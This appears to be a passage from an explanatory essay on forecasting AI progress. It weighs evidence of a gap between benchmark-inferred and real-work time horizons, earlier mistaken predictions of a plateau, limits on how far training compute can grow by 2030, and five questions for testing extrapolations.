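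*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google had published on how often AI completes real research tasks inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed with the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. An extrapolation for September's leading models gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

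This is the best evidence for a slowdown, because it comes from real work. But a constant 33-fold gap would only delay a forecast by about 20 months, which is five doublings at four months each. The claim that the gap is widening is more damaging. It is based on OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew much more slowly between June and October than the trends predicted, but that covers only four months at one company.

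Naam lists three objections from critics: the Capabilities Index may be the wrong basis for the comparison, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some real tasks may be impossible. The third objection could matter a great deal at 80% reliability. If 15% of the tasks that staff give an AI can't be done as described, the AI has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

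Earlier predictions of a plateau have a poor record. In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and GPT-4 came out a year later. Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, then revised the date. In late 2024, reports that pretraining had stalled appeared just as reasoning models doubled the rate at which Epoch AI's index was rising. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that they might be doing so again.

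In each of these failures, the critic identified a real limit on one resource or method, and developers then made progress with another. These cases don't prove that developers will always find an alternative. Optimists have also been wrong: Greenblatt had taken seriously the possibility that horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025, but progress was only somewhat faster than before, and the bigger training runs brought no very large jump.

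### How far compute can grow by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. A 2025 study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, several times the output of a large nuclear reactor. A feasible run might still not happen, because somebody would have to pay for it. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute to slow.

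A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations has 2,000 times the compute of one with 10²⁶. The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of what that buys with unchanged methods:

| | 10²⁶ operations | 2 × 10²⁹ operations | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, refitted constants | 1.880 | 1.833 | 0.047 |
| Loss, original constants | 1.795 | 1.725 | 0.070 |

With the refitted constants, the larger run removes about three-quarters of the remaining reducible loss. It also needs about 700 trillion tokens, more than twice the central estimate of the stock of human text, so the developer would have to repeat text, generate more or accept a smaller reduction in loss. How much a fall of 0.047 matters depends on what the model learns as the loss falls, which the formula does not describe.

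### Questions to ask of any extrapolation

A reader can test most forecasts about larger models with five questions:

1. **What range did the fit cover?** Count it in factors of ten, and leave out models that did no better than guessing. For a trend over time, count the models on each side of any break, since a new slope may rest on only a handful of releases.
2. **How far beyond that range does the forecast go?** Measure from the largest run in the fit, and not from the best system in use. Then ask whether the same method has ever predicted results at a similar distance. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss went 10,000 times beyond its small runs, so a long reach is not fatal by itself.
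3. **What stayed fixed, and will it stay fixed?** On a learning curve this may be the architecture, the source of the data or the number of tokens per parameter. On a trend over time, look for whatever has to keep growing, such as revenue, electricity or the supply of new methods.
4. **What floor does the forecast assume?** Repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest floors that fit the data. If the forecast is for compute, expect the answer to change by much more than the loss does.
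5. **What connects the measure to the ability?** Find out how the test scores an answer, how many tokens the model may use and whether anyone has compared the scores with real work. If the link comes from models with different later training, it may not hold for the next one.
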